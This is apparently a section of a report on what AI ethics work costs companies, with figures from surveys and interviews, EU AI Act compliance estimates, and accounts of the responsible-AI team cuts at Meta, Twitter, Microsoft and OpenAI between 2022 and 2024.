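Both tables assume that a lone payer earns less than it would by refusing. If borrowers could recognise and preferred the bank that tests its models, the lone payer might earn 11 instead of 7, and it would pay even if its rival refused. The 14 people who expected better consumer trust may have had this in mind. The reported answers don't show whether they expected customers to trust their own company more or AI products in general, and the case for a rule depends heavily on which it is.

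Sometimes avoiding harm may cost nothing extra. *Strategies for Designing Responsibly within a Capitalist Enterprise* (2026) agrees that lawmaking is slow, but recommends that teams generate several designs before choosing one, in the hope of finding one that earns as much without the harm. This seems more promising for a manipulative sign-up page, which a designer can replace, than for the bank's test, which takes paid hours whatever the design.

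"Afford" is also too strong a word. In both tables, the only company that pays still makes a profit of 7, which a company with comfortable margins can choose to accept. Anthropic accepted a far larger loss of revenue when it stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies. But a small lender whose normal profit was 2 could not absorb a drop of 3. The claim is therefore more believable for firms with thin margins than for the market as a whole.

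### From 54 responses to "organizations across sectors"

Morley and colleagues called their work a pilot study, said the numbers were too small for statistical significance and asked others to repeat it with a more diverse group. The study was small even for its field. In the research Deng and colleagues reviewed, interview studies averaged 27 participants and surveys averaged 201, though a few surveys of around 1,000 people raise the survey average.

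*The Return on Investment in AI Ethics* (Bevilacqua, Berente and colleagues, 2023) left out those cautions when it introduced its framework. It reported that "participants from organizations across sectors" had struggled to justify the costs. This is literally accurate, since the respondents worked in healthcare, retail, finance, government and other fields. But the original paper names eight sectors, with fewer than seven respondents each on average, and does not compare them. The new sentence also omits that the sample was so small, that under a third of it named extra cost, and that the interviewees all came from one country.

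Bevilacqua's January 2024 summary of the framework for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute did not mention the survey. It said that organisations may ask what they will get in return for ethics spending, and that a general "lack of organizational understanding" had motivated the work. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues' 2025 study of managers, in which four of the framework's five authors took part, cited the framework and not the survey. The original statement described only some of the people who answered a survey link, but it was now applied to organisations and attributed to the framework.

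The broader statement may well be true. The earlier interviews by Rakova, Madaio and their colleagues independently support it. In more recent interviews, described in the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI*, engineers knew and cared about ethical risks but worked under deadlines and rewards that favoured speed. These studies make it likely that the problem is common, but they cannot show how common, because they too relied on small groups of people who agreed to talk.

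*Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025) cites the same paper for a different point, the lack of comprehensive guidelines and tools, which was Morley and colleagues' original concern. It also dates the paper to 2023, as Deng and colleagues do, because the journal put it online in November 2021 but assigned it to a 2023 volume. The later date makes the evidence look newer than it is. Morley and colleagues submitted the paper in May 2021, so every survey response predates ChatGPT by at least 18 months.

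## What the work costs in start-ups, small firms and regulated sectors, studied since 2021

Seventeen of the 54 people who answered Morley's survey said that ethical design costs extra, but their answers don't show how much. Since 2021 a few researchers have come closer to an amount by counting hours in software projects, asking start-ups what their principles made them give up, and interviewing people outside the big technology companies. The European Union's AI Act has also prompted estimates in euros, but these cover only the cost of obeying that law and exclude anything a company does voluntarily.

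### Counting the hours in three projects

Kemell and Vakkuri (2024), in *What Is the Cost of AI Ethics?*, borrowed their categories from research on software quality, which firms also used to neglect when a launch date was close. That research divides the costs of quality into the cost of doing the work (training, reviews and testing) and the cost of not doing it (repairs before release, and support calls, damages and lawsuits afterwards).

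Kemell and Vakkuri's version for ethics has three parts. The initial investment covers experts, training, new methods and documentation. Maintenance covers recurring costs such as salaries and meetings. Revenues are the gains, including extra sales and savings from avoided failures. If a bank tests its loan model for bias, writing the test is investment, rerunning it after each update is maintenance, and the savings from avoiding a scandal count as revenue.

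They applied these categories to three small projects. In one, a single developer took on the ethics work for a blockchain system. In another, a team of four built a prototype that made predictions for use in education. In the third, a design agency commissioned voice-recognition software from a consultancy and specifically asked for it to be ethical. The two machine-learning teams used ECCOLA, a method for building ethics into development that Kemell and Vakkuri had helped create.

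The voice-recognition project has the fullest record of who attended the opening meetings:

| Meeting | Length | People | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to include ethics | 1 hour | 4 | 4 |
| Training in the method | 1.5 hours | 12 | 18 |
| Planning the ethics work | 2.5 hours | 8 | 20 |
| **Total** | | | **42** |

At the engineer's rate of $15,000 a month used earlier, 42 hours cost about $3,900. The developers spent 16 of those hours, the client's staff 18 and the ethics experts 8, so a manager who budgeted only for developers would have missed more than half the cost.

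For all three projects, the paper has a question mark in place of what may be the largest item, the hours developers spent using the ethical method while they built the software. If four developers each spent an hour a week on it for six months, that would add 104 hours, more than twice the total for the opening meetings.

A ready-made method did not reliably save time. The blockchain developer had to adapt guidance meant for AI, which took repeated discussion. The education team could follow ECCOLA from the start, but its project used more staff time because more people took part.

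Near the end of the voice-recognition project, the team looked for savings and cut the tasks specifically about ethics. The client had asked for ethical software but now considered it a secondary priority. Kemell and Vakkuri infer that the possible gains no longer seemed worth the resources, though nobody had measured the return.

The three projects were prototypes, so they had no revenue to set against the hours. Kemell and Vakkuri collected the data to develop ECCOLA, not to study costs, and they warn that they may have missed some activities. They also had no comparable project without ethics work. The 42 hours are best read as a minimum for starting ethics work on a small prototype.

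### Data and customers that start-ups gave up

If a company's principles stop it from using its best data, that costs it much more than meetings do. For *Ethical AI development*, Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) asked AI start-ups about such sacrifices between January and March 2021. They contacted 3,790 companies and received 225 responses. The companies had 36 employees on average, and almost half had ten or fewer.

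Of the start-ups in the analysis, 93 (58%) had a set of ethical AI principles. Because of those principles, 37 of the 93 (40%) had turned down business and 33 (35%) had dropped training data, which is 23% and 21% of all the start-ups in the analysis. Seven percent of all the start-ups had dismissed an employee for the same reason. More than half of the 93 had taken at least one of these three steps. The others may never have faced a conflict between their principles and their profits, or may have ignored their principles when one arose.

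None of these answers includes a cost. Turning down business could mean refusing a small trial or the company's largest contract. The cost of dropping data depends on whether the company can replace it. Suppose a start-up removes 30,000 of its 100,000 labelled photographs because the people in them never gave permission. If replacements cost €1 each, it can restore its collection for €30,000. If nobody sells suitable photographs, it has to accept a less accurate model or spend months collecting its own.

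Some spending had no direct link to the principles. For example, 46% of the start-ups had considered diversity when choosing training data, 35% had sought expert advice and 27% had offered training on unconscious bias. The survey did not give the cost of these steps either.

In a study by Bessen and colleagues, start-ups that shared data with a large technology company were 23 percentage points more likely to have turned down business for ethical reasons, and 15 points more likely to have dropped data. The large companies may have taught their partners about ethics, or insisted on it to limit their own liability. Careful start-ups may also have been more attractive partners. The researchers make no claim about which explanation is right. If the partner insisted, the start-up had to drop some data to get other data, and a manager should count both the loss and the gain.

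Only 6% of the companies responded. The researchers adjusted for differences in age and location between those that responded and those that didn't, but couldn't adjust for founders' interest in ethics. Respondents may also have credited their principles with decisions they would have made anyway.

Even a small sacrifice can be serious for a young company. Impink (2024) argues that ethical steps are costly for start-ups because these firms have no slack, meaning spare money or staff. A start-up with €900,000 in the bank that spends €100,000 a month has nine months to find customers or investors. If replacing the photographs delays its launch by three months, the delay uses up a third of that time. An established company with the same delay loses three months of sales from one product.

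### When better testing makes a product look worse

Lost accuracy is an especially awkward cost because a model's reported accuracy sometimes falls even though the model has not become worse. Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs from 20 early-stage US start-ups for *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*. One entrepreneur had included more varied training data so that his company's models would work better for people and situations they had not seen before. His results then looked worse than those of competitors who used narrower, less realistic data, which damaged the company's credibility.

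For example, one company might train and test a model on scans from a single hospital. The model is right 95% of the time there but would be right only 80% of the time elsewhere. A competitor uses scans from 20 hospitals, and its model is right 90% of the time in all of them. The competitor's product is better for most buyers, but an investor comparing the two advertised figures will prefer the first company, so the competitor may lose the investment after paying for the extra scans.

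Another entrepreneur said that outsiders expected to see accuracy of at least 90%, whatever the figure measured. If a model fell short with three guesses at the right answer, the company could report its accuracy with five guesses instead, which would raise the figure without any change to the model.

One entrepreneur's experience can't show how often varied data costs a company money, but Hopkins and Booth (2021) independently found the same pressure in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*. The teams they interviewed often used accuracy figures to satisfy investors, which could lead them to prioritize varied data less.

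Some investors dismissed technical presentations as "science projects", but one founder looked for investors who would accept losing some sales for the sake of shared values. That founder had also refused requests from clients. Another founder found that publishing scientific references attracted good early users. Many of the entrepreneurs exaggerated in their marketing but tested carefully in private. This is an unusual form of decoupling, because their daily practice was better than their public message.

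### More freedom, less money

Hopkins and Booth interviewed 17 people, mostly from start-ups. The others included staff at two listed companies, an analyst in a city government and an investor. People in these organisations generally had more power to make decisions than employees of large technology companies, but fewer resources. An engineer might be able to test a model for bias without a senior sponsor, but have no money to fix what the test found.

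Two models trained on the same data can have different faults, so a wealthy company may train several and release the best. A pet-care start-up that analysed videos of dogs could not afford to do this. Each time it retrained its model on new data, performance could fall unpredictably, so it put off adding more varied data until users needed it. Old versions of data and models help engineers trace faults, but the start-up could store them only because Google had given it free credit for cloud computing.

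A shopping start-up considered promoting a wider range of brands, but some supplied messy data that would have cost too much to clean. It kept recommending a small set of familiar brands, and those it left out lost possible sales. Other companies wanted to explain their models' decisions to users but found the tools too expensive to develop, and one said outside consultants cost too much.

The most time any interviewee reported was more than six months of engineering time, which a listed company spent complying with the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. If that means six months of one engineer's work, it would take up about 0.5% of a year's engineering time at a company with 100 engineers and 25% at a company with two. The company also said the work had greatly improved how it handled data. Most of the other interviewees said privacy laws had not substantially affected their work.

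Ethics toolkits take time to use even when they are free. For *Building Trustworthy AI Solutions* (2021), Crockett, Colyer and colleagues held roundtables and workshops in Britain to find out why small businesses rarely used the available toolkits. Their list of barriers begins with a shortage of people, time and skills. Business owners described guidance from the data-protection regulator as long and complicated, and said they would need time to learn how the toolkits applied to their own work. The roundtables also included politicians and officials, so the list does not come only from small firms.

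The researchers then had experts score 77 toolkits on 33 criteria. The toolkits did worst on practical matters such as examples and training. Even the highest-ranked one, from Microsoft, had no examples and no training guide. A firm that spent half an hour looking at each toolkit would need about a working week before it had applied any of them. In Australia, Wright, Zhou and colleagues also reported in *SMEs and Explainable AI* (2022) that smaller firms were less likely to have the time or resources to study ethical principles.

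Buying an audit saves staff time, but a small firm may not have the money. IEEE's *How Small Businesses Can Build Trust Through AI Ethics Certification* gives the example of a company with a yearly IT budget of $100,000 that cannot spend $50,000 on auditing one system. IEEE promotes certification, and the figures are illustrative rather than taken from a survey of audit prices.

### Health care, lending and public bodies

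In regulated sectors, a company may have to prove its product is safe as well as make it safe, and the proof can be harder to afford. Seven of Winecoff and Watkins' interviewees worked in health care. Almost everyone who discussed approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medical regulator, found the process legally or financially difficult. One entrepreneur thought the FDA asked for relatively little data but that clearance was still expensive. Another said their company's model already performed well enough, and that the company would seek approval as soon as possible if the process cost less.

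A third entrepreneur's company was developing AI that she believed could save lives. One planned product would have told doctors that a medical test was normal, which meant ruling out every possible problem. She said FDA approval would have required the system to do "better than humanly possible". The company switched to a product she considered more profitable but less useful to society, partly because of the cost and difficulty of approval. Any loss to patients, or benefit to them from the FDA's caution, was an externality.

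A public body has no sales to lose, but careful work can still leave other work undone. Hopkins and Booth interviewed a city analyst who had about the same resources as the smallest start-ups. But the analyst was the only interviewee to describe an effort to write down what the team learned about its data, and Hopkins and Booth suspected this was because the team worked in a public office.

If the bank operated in Europe, its bias test would be part of a larger set of duties. The AI Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk, along with certain uses in areas such as education and policing. Developers of high-risk systems must assess risks, use good data, keep records and show that the system is accurate and secure. A bank that already did some of this would pay less to comply, but it would be hard to separate the cost of ethics from the cost of ordinary good engineering.

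### The price of one high-risk system under the AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it published a cost study by the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, the study put compliance costs at 17% of total AI investment. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explained that this percentage applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that weren't already doing any of the required work.

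Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission an estimate that the work on a single AI system would cost €23,850 to €40,400. A company may also need a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. CEPS estimated that a new one would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. This could cost a small firm far more than the work on the AI system itself.

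The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, used figures from the same study to reach much higher totals. It said the law would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025, and that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS objected to both claims.

CEPS was right to dispute the €30 billion figure. It appears to be 17% of all AI investment, although the study assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk. Counting only that 10% would reduce the total to about €3 billion, and excluding work that companies already did would reduce it further. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk, which would give €1.5 billion to €4.5 billion.

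The €400,000 figure is easier to defend. It is roughly the highest set-up cost plus one year of maintenance, so it is a reasonable upper estimate of the first-year cost for a company without a quality management system. It is misleading as a price per product, because the company can reuse the procedures for its next product.

The disagreement therefore depends on how many companies already have such procedures. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff said they had left out the cost of quality management systems because most companies making AI systems already had them. Hopkins and Booth's interviews give some reason to doubt this for small firms, where people often shared what they knew about data and models in conversation and rarely wrote it down. Seventeen interviews can't settle the question for Europe, but the assumption seems safer for a maker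 of medical equipment than for a new software company.

Industry estimates are higher. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association (KIBV) that puts operating costs at €300,000 a year, and lists more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. The association's members would benefit from lighter rules. Its submission on changing the law (KIBV, 2026) quotes a company that had spent "enormous resources" on staff and consultants without adding value to its product. A small legal-technology firm complained of about 1,000 pages of rules. Reading them at three minutes a page would take 50 hours, so the larger burden is probably working out which rules apply and changing the product to meet them.

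All these figures are forecasts. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, and Mills gives 2 December 2027 as the new deadline for standalone high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's guide *AI Act* (2025, since updated), the law will take full effect in 2028. The 2021 estimates were also based on the Commission's first proposal, which later changed.

Experts disagree about whether the amendments reduced the cost or only postponed it. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has merely bought time. But ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes simpler obligations for smaller organisations as well as delays. Companies also have clearer instructions than they did in 2021. In August 2026 the Estonian standards body, EVS, announced a European standard for the quality management systems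 that the law requires (*EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act*, 2026).

Compliance costs given as a percentage of a system's cost can mislead when much of the work is the same for cheap and expensive systems. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) covers draft rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as chatbots. It assumes that five people work full-time for three months at San Francisco salaries, and that the model fails its first outside evaluation and needs a second. Even so, compliance comes to between 0.07% and 1.34% of the capital cost of building the model. The percentage is so low mainly because the models cost so much, though the rules also differ from those for high-risk systems.

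### The same cost in a firm of 10 and a firm of 10,000

Suppose a firm with 10 employees and a firm with 10,000 each need a new quality management system. Both pay €261,500 to set it up, the middle of CEPS's range, and €71,400 a year to maintain it. If the average employee costs €70,000 a year, the burden looks like this:

| | 10 employees | 10,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payroll | €700,000 | €700 million |
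| Cost in the first year | €332,900 | €332,900 |
| First-year cost per employee | €33,290 | €33 |
| First-year cost as a share of payroll | 48% | 0.05% |
| Average yearly cost over five years | €123,700 | €123,700 |
| Five-year average as a share of payroll | 18% | 0.02% |

Over five years, the expense is equivalent to losing almost two of the small firm's ten employees, but it would barely affect the large firm.

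The large firm would probably need a more elaborate system, because it has more teams and products. If it spent 20 times as much, its first-year cost would be about €666 per employee, still one-fiftieth of the small firm's cost per employee. The gap is smaller for work that a firm has to repeat for every system. At €30,000 each, one high-risk system would cost the small firm €3,000 per employee, while 100 would cost the large firm €300 per employee. Lost sales do not follow this pattern, because a large company that refuses a group of customers can lose far more than a small one, as Anthropic did.

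The small firm could avoid the quality management system by buying its AI instead of building it, because that duty falls on the provider of a high-risk system. A provider with 100 customers could recover the average yearly cost by charging each €1,237. The buyer would still carry some of the legal risk, as Mills points out. It would also have less control over how the system works, and one fewer small company would be developing AI. People with experience at the self-driving start-up PerceptIn warned in *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*, published by the HKS Student Policy Review, that compliance costs could eventually leave a few giant firms in control of the technology.

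## Cuts to ethics teams, 2022 to 2024

Large technology companies can afford responsible-AI staff more easily than small ones can, but several of them closed teams working on responsible AI between 2022 and 2024. The closures may reflect a judgment that ethics spending returned too little. Assessing that requires knowing what happened to the staff and their work, and what else might lead a company to close a small team.

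### The closures at Meta, Twitter and Microsoft

In September 2022 Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen engineers, ethics specialists and others who looked for possible harms in new products. The vice president who founded the team had praised its work in a blog post only a year earlier (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). Meta had just reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and its share price had more than halved that year. Meta said most of the team would move to other roles but did not guarantee everyone a job.

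Twitter cut its ethics team more abruptly. Rumman Chowdhury ran the machine-learning ethics team, which studied whether the site's algorithms treated people fairly and offered prizes to outsiders who found bias in them. In November 2022, about a week after Elon Musk took over the company, he laid off Chowdhury and all but one of the team's 18 members, according to a Washington Post story reposted by Prasashan. The staff had expected the layoffs and, according to Business Insider's summary of a Wired article, hurried to publish their research before the sale went through. Twitter did not answer the Post's questions about the closure.

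Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped designers and engineers apply the company's AI principles to products. It had about 30 people in 2020, but Microsoft cut it to about seven in a reorganisation in October 2022, mostly by moving people elsewhere in the company. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes a recording of the meeting that followed. John Montgomery, a vice president, told the team that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed". He said the team was "evolving" and would not go away. On 6 March 2023 Microsoft told the remaining members that it was closing the team.

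In November 2023 Meta also split up its Responsible AI team, separate from the one it had closed the year before. Most members moved to the group building generative AI and some to AI infrastructure, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023). Maginative's *Meta Disbands Responsible AI Team* reports the company's explanation that the change would help it meet future demands. A need to save money does not explain the change well, because Meta's revenue was growing strongly again.

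Smaller cuts attracted less attention. In summer 2022, Snap let go one of its few full-time specialists in machine-learning fairness, which derailed a new working group on the subject. Amazon's streaming service Twitch laid off its handful of responsible-AI staff in March 2023. According to Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, the Financial Times also reported cuts at Google, but a Google spokesperson called the claims inaccurate.

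### Where the work went

Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules, and said that hundreds of other employees worked on AI ethics. Former members of the closed team thought employees needed help applying the rules. One told Platformer that colleagues would read the office's principles and say they didn't know how these applied to their work.

In 2026 Microsoft still runs a large programme of product reviews. Kevin Scott, whose wish for speed Montgomery had cited, helps lead the council that oversees it. The team Microsoft closed had tried to change products, but the number of reviews doesn't show how often a review did that.

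Meta said that the people it moved would keep supporting responsible AI across the company. One reasonable argument for such a move is that a specialist inside a product team hears about plans earlier. Even Chowdhury saw possible benefits, if the companies were serious about it. But the specialist loses independence. If the bank moved its bias tester into the loan-model team, the manager whose launch she might delay would write her annual review. The accounts would also include her salary in the cost of the loan model, so they wouldn't show whether she worked on bias five days a week or one day a month. The number of people Meta transferred is therefore weak evidence of how much of their old work continued.

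### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

Interviews from the same years help explain why these teams were so easy to close. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former responsible-AI staff at technology companies. Four of them worked in machine learning without an ethics role. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the interviews may leave out some of the worst disputes.

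Colleagues were mostly friendly towards ethics staff, but product managers controlled the money and held the authority, and companies judged those managers by what they launched. Ethics staff who needed to relabel a dataset sometimes had to ask a product team to pay for it from its project budget. Teams also tended to ask for advice only after they had trained a model, when any serious change would delay the launch. A manager who meets the ethics team only at that point sees it mainly as a source of delay, and that reputation hurts the team when budgets tighten.

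It also leaves one person to deliver the bad news. An interviewee called Dave (the names are pseudonyms) had started his company's AI ethics work, but left because he expected to be the one telling teams to stop a launch and felt he would have no protection if he did. He said ethics staff were often too junior to make such decisions but still felt the pressure of them.

The second barrier was the difficulty of measuring a return. James, a doctoral student, interned for three months at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by slowing users down to prevent harm. He never saw evidence that strong, partly because the company's data systems were not built to produce it. Earlier interviewees had rarely described any real attempt to measure a return, though three months is a short trial.

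New features and safeguards also faced different standards of proof. A new feature needed only to raise engagement, which the company measured every day, but a safeguard that lowered engagement needed near-certain evidence of future harm. Without that evidence, the company carried on as before. Staff carried the risk because their promotions, like those of the earlier interviewees, depended on the company's main metrics.

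Frequent reorganisation was the third barrier. James had three bosses in his three months and could not find out what earlier staff had already tried. For people without formal authority, a reorganisation can undo most of what they have achieved. Suppose the bank's bias tester needs six months to win the loan team's trust, and the bank reorganises every year. She then has only six useful months a year, so the bank gets half the work for the same salary. Her new manager may know her salary but not which problems she prevented. If she raises a concern the following week, nobody there remembers that her old manager agreed with her.

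Several interviewees said these risks fell more heavily on people from marginalised groups, who felt more obliged to speak up and met more hostility when they did. One woman of colour described colleagues who treated tearing people down as a normal part of engineering.

Ali and colleagues call the result decoupling. The term usually refers to a gap between policy and daily work, but they add a second form, in which a company carries out its policy without achieving the policy's aim. For example, a bank might run a bias test, find a gap and launch the model anyway. The researchers found signs of both forms. They wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms, and of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. One director said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, although academics had publicly criticised the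 company's algorithms for racial bias several times. Six replies are too few to support a percentage, but managers who have never heard of a team are unlikely to defend its budget.

### People who stopped without being laid off

A company can also lose ethics staff without closing a team. Varanasi and Goyal (2023), in *It is currently hodgepodge*, interviewed 23 practitioners from 10 organisations between April and June 2022, before the closures at Meta, Twitter and Microsoft. Some had taken on responsible-AI work on top of their ordinary jobs, like the volunteers in the earlier studies. Five said that leading this work had burdened their working lives, and two had given it up because they could not combine unpredictable ethics requests with their own work.

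Two people out of 23 can't be used to estimate a resignation rate, because the researchers looked for people who were active in responsible AI and were likely to miss anyone who had quit long before. But newspapers don't report when a designer stops checking for bias, so published layoffs may understate the total loss of such work.

The interviews also show how measurement affected which ethical aims practitioners pursued. Eighteen of the 23 felt comfortable discussing privacy and security, which had established methods and often dedicated staff. Three described setting aside aims that had no benchmark. Avoiding harm in general, for example, was harder to work on than making a model's decisions interpretable, for which engineers had standard techniques.

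A team building software to manage street lights wanted to prioritize high-crime areas, where a blackout would be most dangerous. The client, an energy business, objected that vandals would break the lights again and create a backlog of repairs. The request was postponed, and the team eventually stopped pursuing it. The client may have been right about its own costs, but it left out the safety of people walking home in the dark, which was an externality.

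A manager who ran a company's central ethics advisory service said that some teams came with a list of possible harms, some came only because they had been told to, and others did not know the service existed.

### Measuring a problem without being able to fix it

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 US-based professionals from eight companies between February and July 2023, while the layoffs continued. Several lost their jobs before or after the interview. The researchers asked what ethics staff had managed to change in products.

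They found that staff had far more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it. One team got a fairness metric into its company's A/B testing platform, which compares two versions of a feature on real users. Engineers could then see fairness figures beside the business ones, but they did not have to act on them. Another participant joined a major launch three months before release and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." That company had well-defined ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure.

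Ethics staff did win some changes. Where reviews were mandatory, staff could require essential fixes before release and schedule slower ones for later versions. They also built harmful-content filters that any team in the company could use. One group wanted to restrict sensitive requests to a new generative AI product, but the product team saw the ability to make such requests as a selling point, so it kept that feature and accepted stricter limits elsewhere. Quick fixes were common and could go wrong. One company rushed out a list of blocked words before a public demonstration, and the list broke other systems.

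In 2022, Microsoft's Ethics and Society team warned in a memo that the company's new image generator could copy living artists' styles so closely that complaints would damage Microsoft's brand. The team suggested blocking artists' names and creating a marketplace for their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in test countries, but Microsoft said it had modified the tool in response to the memo.

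Ahlawat and colleagues call the outcome "minimum viable ethics", after the software industry's habit of releasing the simplest version of a product that works. Staff could get a change made if it reduced legal risk, improved the product for many users or responded to a public scandal. One product manager said that if a fairness problem posed no legal risk and fixing it would hurt the product, there was "virtually no way" to get the work started.

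Interview participants said it was hard to evaluate the harm they had averted, even after a product changed. One contrasted this with being able to promise a 20% contribution to the company's main target by the end of a quarter. Ahlawat and colleagues concluded that this difficulty made keeping funding and support a constant struggle.

But a team without authority may also have a low return, even when that return is measured well. The bank's bias test had an ROI of 20% only if the bank acted on the results. If it acts on one warning in four, the expected benefit falls from $120,000 to $30,000 and the ROI to −70%. A finance chief who then closed the team would be responding to a real loss, but the bank would have caused that loss by ignoring most of the warnings.

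### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In March 2023, while other companies were making cuts, OpenAI said it was expanding its safety teams. That July it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to a new superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves.

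The trade-off was unusually clear, because a chip running a safety experiment can't also train or run a product. The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, since it covered only the computing power OpenAI already had. If the company's total later grew fivefold, the pledged amount would fall from 20% of it to 4%.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and never supplied the promised share of computing power. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into the rest of its research, an explanation much like Microsoft's. If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI could have measured this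 gap between policy and practice exactly, because companies meter computing time. The episode provides little evidence about the return on the research, which concerned systems that did not yet exist.

Departing staff were still making similar complaints in 2026. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned that autumn after three and a half years. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and said it rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch story, quotes his argument that finding and fixing problems by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it keeps improving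 its safety measures. Weeks earlier, it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra over its researchers' security concerns. Robinson objected mainly to the company's speed, which was the first of the barriers that Ali and colleagues described.

### Did unclear returns cause the cuts?

Chowdhury told the Washington Post that companies see AI ethics as "a cost center, not a revenue center". About a year before Twitter closed her team, Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* had praised its work but noted that any executive could easily make a case against funding it. These comments suggest that the team was vulnerable, but they don't show that Twitter closed it because its return was unclear.

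General cost-cutting is the obvious alternative. Technology companies laid off more than 300,000 people between early 2022 and March 2023, and Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns* put the number of ethics staff affected in the dozens. But the ethics teams did much worse than their companies as a whole:

| Company | Ethics team | Whole company |
|---|---|---|
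| Twitter, November 2022 | 17 of 18 laid off (94%) | About 3,500 laid off (50%) |
| Microsoft, early 2023 | Last seven or so members lost their posts (100%) | 10,000 laid off (just under 5%) |
| Twitch, March 2023 | Whole team, a handful of people (100%) | About 400 of 2,500 laid off (16%) |

The Twitter total comes from The Hill. If Musk had chosen half the staff by tossing a coin for each person, the chance of losing at least 17 of these 18 would have been about 1 in 14,000, but companies often close whole teams, so a small team will usually lose either everyone or nobody. The Microsoft figure depends on the starting date. Fewer than a third of the 30 people on the team at its peak were laid off, because most of the others had moved to different jobs.

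A more useful comparison is with other small teams that did no ethics work. VentureBeat reported that when Meta laid off 13% of its staff in November 2022, it cut an entire 50-person research group that worked on machine-learning infrastructure. Twitter later laid off about 40 data scientists and engineers who worked on advertising, Woo reported in *Musk Lays Off Twitter Engineers Working on Advertising, As Ad Revenue Shrinks*. Advertising was Twitter's main source of income, so a clear link to revenue did not protect everyone. These are only two cases, but they show that an ethics team could have closed in those months for reasons unrelated to its ethics work.

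The recording suggests that Microsoft cut its team to move faster. The company had told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year, or about $5.5 million a day. At the earlier example's rate of $15,000 a month each, seven employees would cost about $1.3 million a year. If a single point of market share was at stake, one day's delay could cost more revenue than four years of the team's pay. Revenue is not profit, and a short delay might not have lost Microsoft any customers. Still, executives who thought in these terms would have worried far more about a delay than about the salaries. If this explanation is right, the team was hard to justify mainly because the possible cost of listening to it was large and easy to calculate, and less because its benefit was unclear.

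Musk may also have cut the team because he disliked what he thought it stood for. He could not have measured its return in a week. Chowdhury said, in an interview quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), that people misunderstood her team's scientific work as part of a "woke liberal agenda". Bove reported that the team was cut a few days before the mass layoff, which would suggest that Musk singled it out, but Gizmodo found team members describing themselves as part of the mass layoff. Ethics teams can also create legal trouble by putting risks in writing, since a court may later order the company to hand over its documents. An executive who feared this would think the team's return was clearly negative.

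Budget papers could help separate these explanations by showing whether executives had asked the teams for financial results and been dissatisfied with the answers. In the quoted parts of the Microsoft recording, Montgomery mentions pressure and speed but not returns. Researchers could also compare ethics teams with groups whose benefits are just as hard to measure but which cannot delay a launch, such as brand advertising teams. If companies cut both equally, unclear returns or general savings would be the better explanation. If they spared the advertising teams, the ethics teams' power to delay or embarrass the company probably mattered more.

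Some companies say they merged their ethics teams into product groups. The most useful record for checking this would be how the transferred employees spent their working hours. The company had reorganised the work if they were still spending most of their time on responsible AI a year later, but had cut it without laying them off if they had moved on to building features.

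## Attempts to calculate the return, 2023 to 2025

James, the intern, never found convincing proof that a safeguard would pay for itself. In September 2023, Bevilacqua and colleagues from the University of Notre Dame and IBM proposed a formula for the kind of figure he had been looking for. Their Holistic Return on Ethics (HROE) combines financial, reputational and capability returns in a single ROI.

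### Three kinds of return

The financial return covers extra revenue, avoided costs and easier access to capital. If a bank removes bias from its loan model, it may gain good customers it used to turn away and avoid a fine.

The reputational return is the money a company gains because people think better of it. Bevilacqua and colleagues suggest looking for signs such as successful audits, press coverage and employer ratings. A better reputation might make customers more loyal or staff less likely to leave, and the company then has to put a dollar value on the change.

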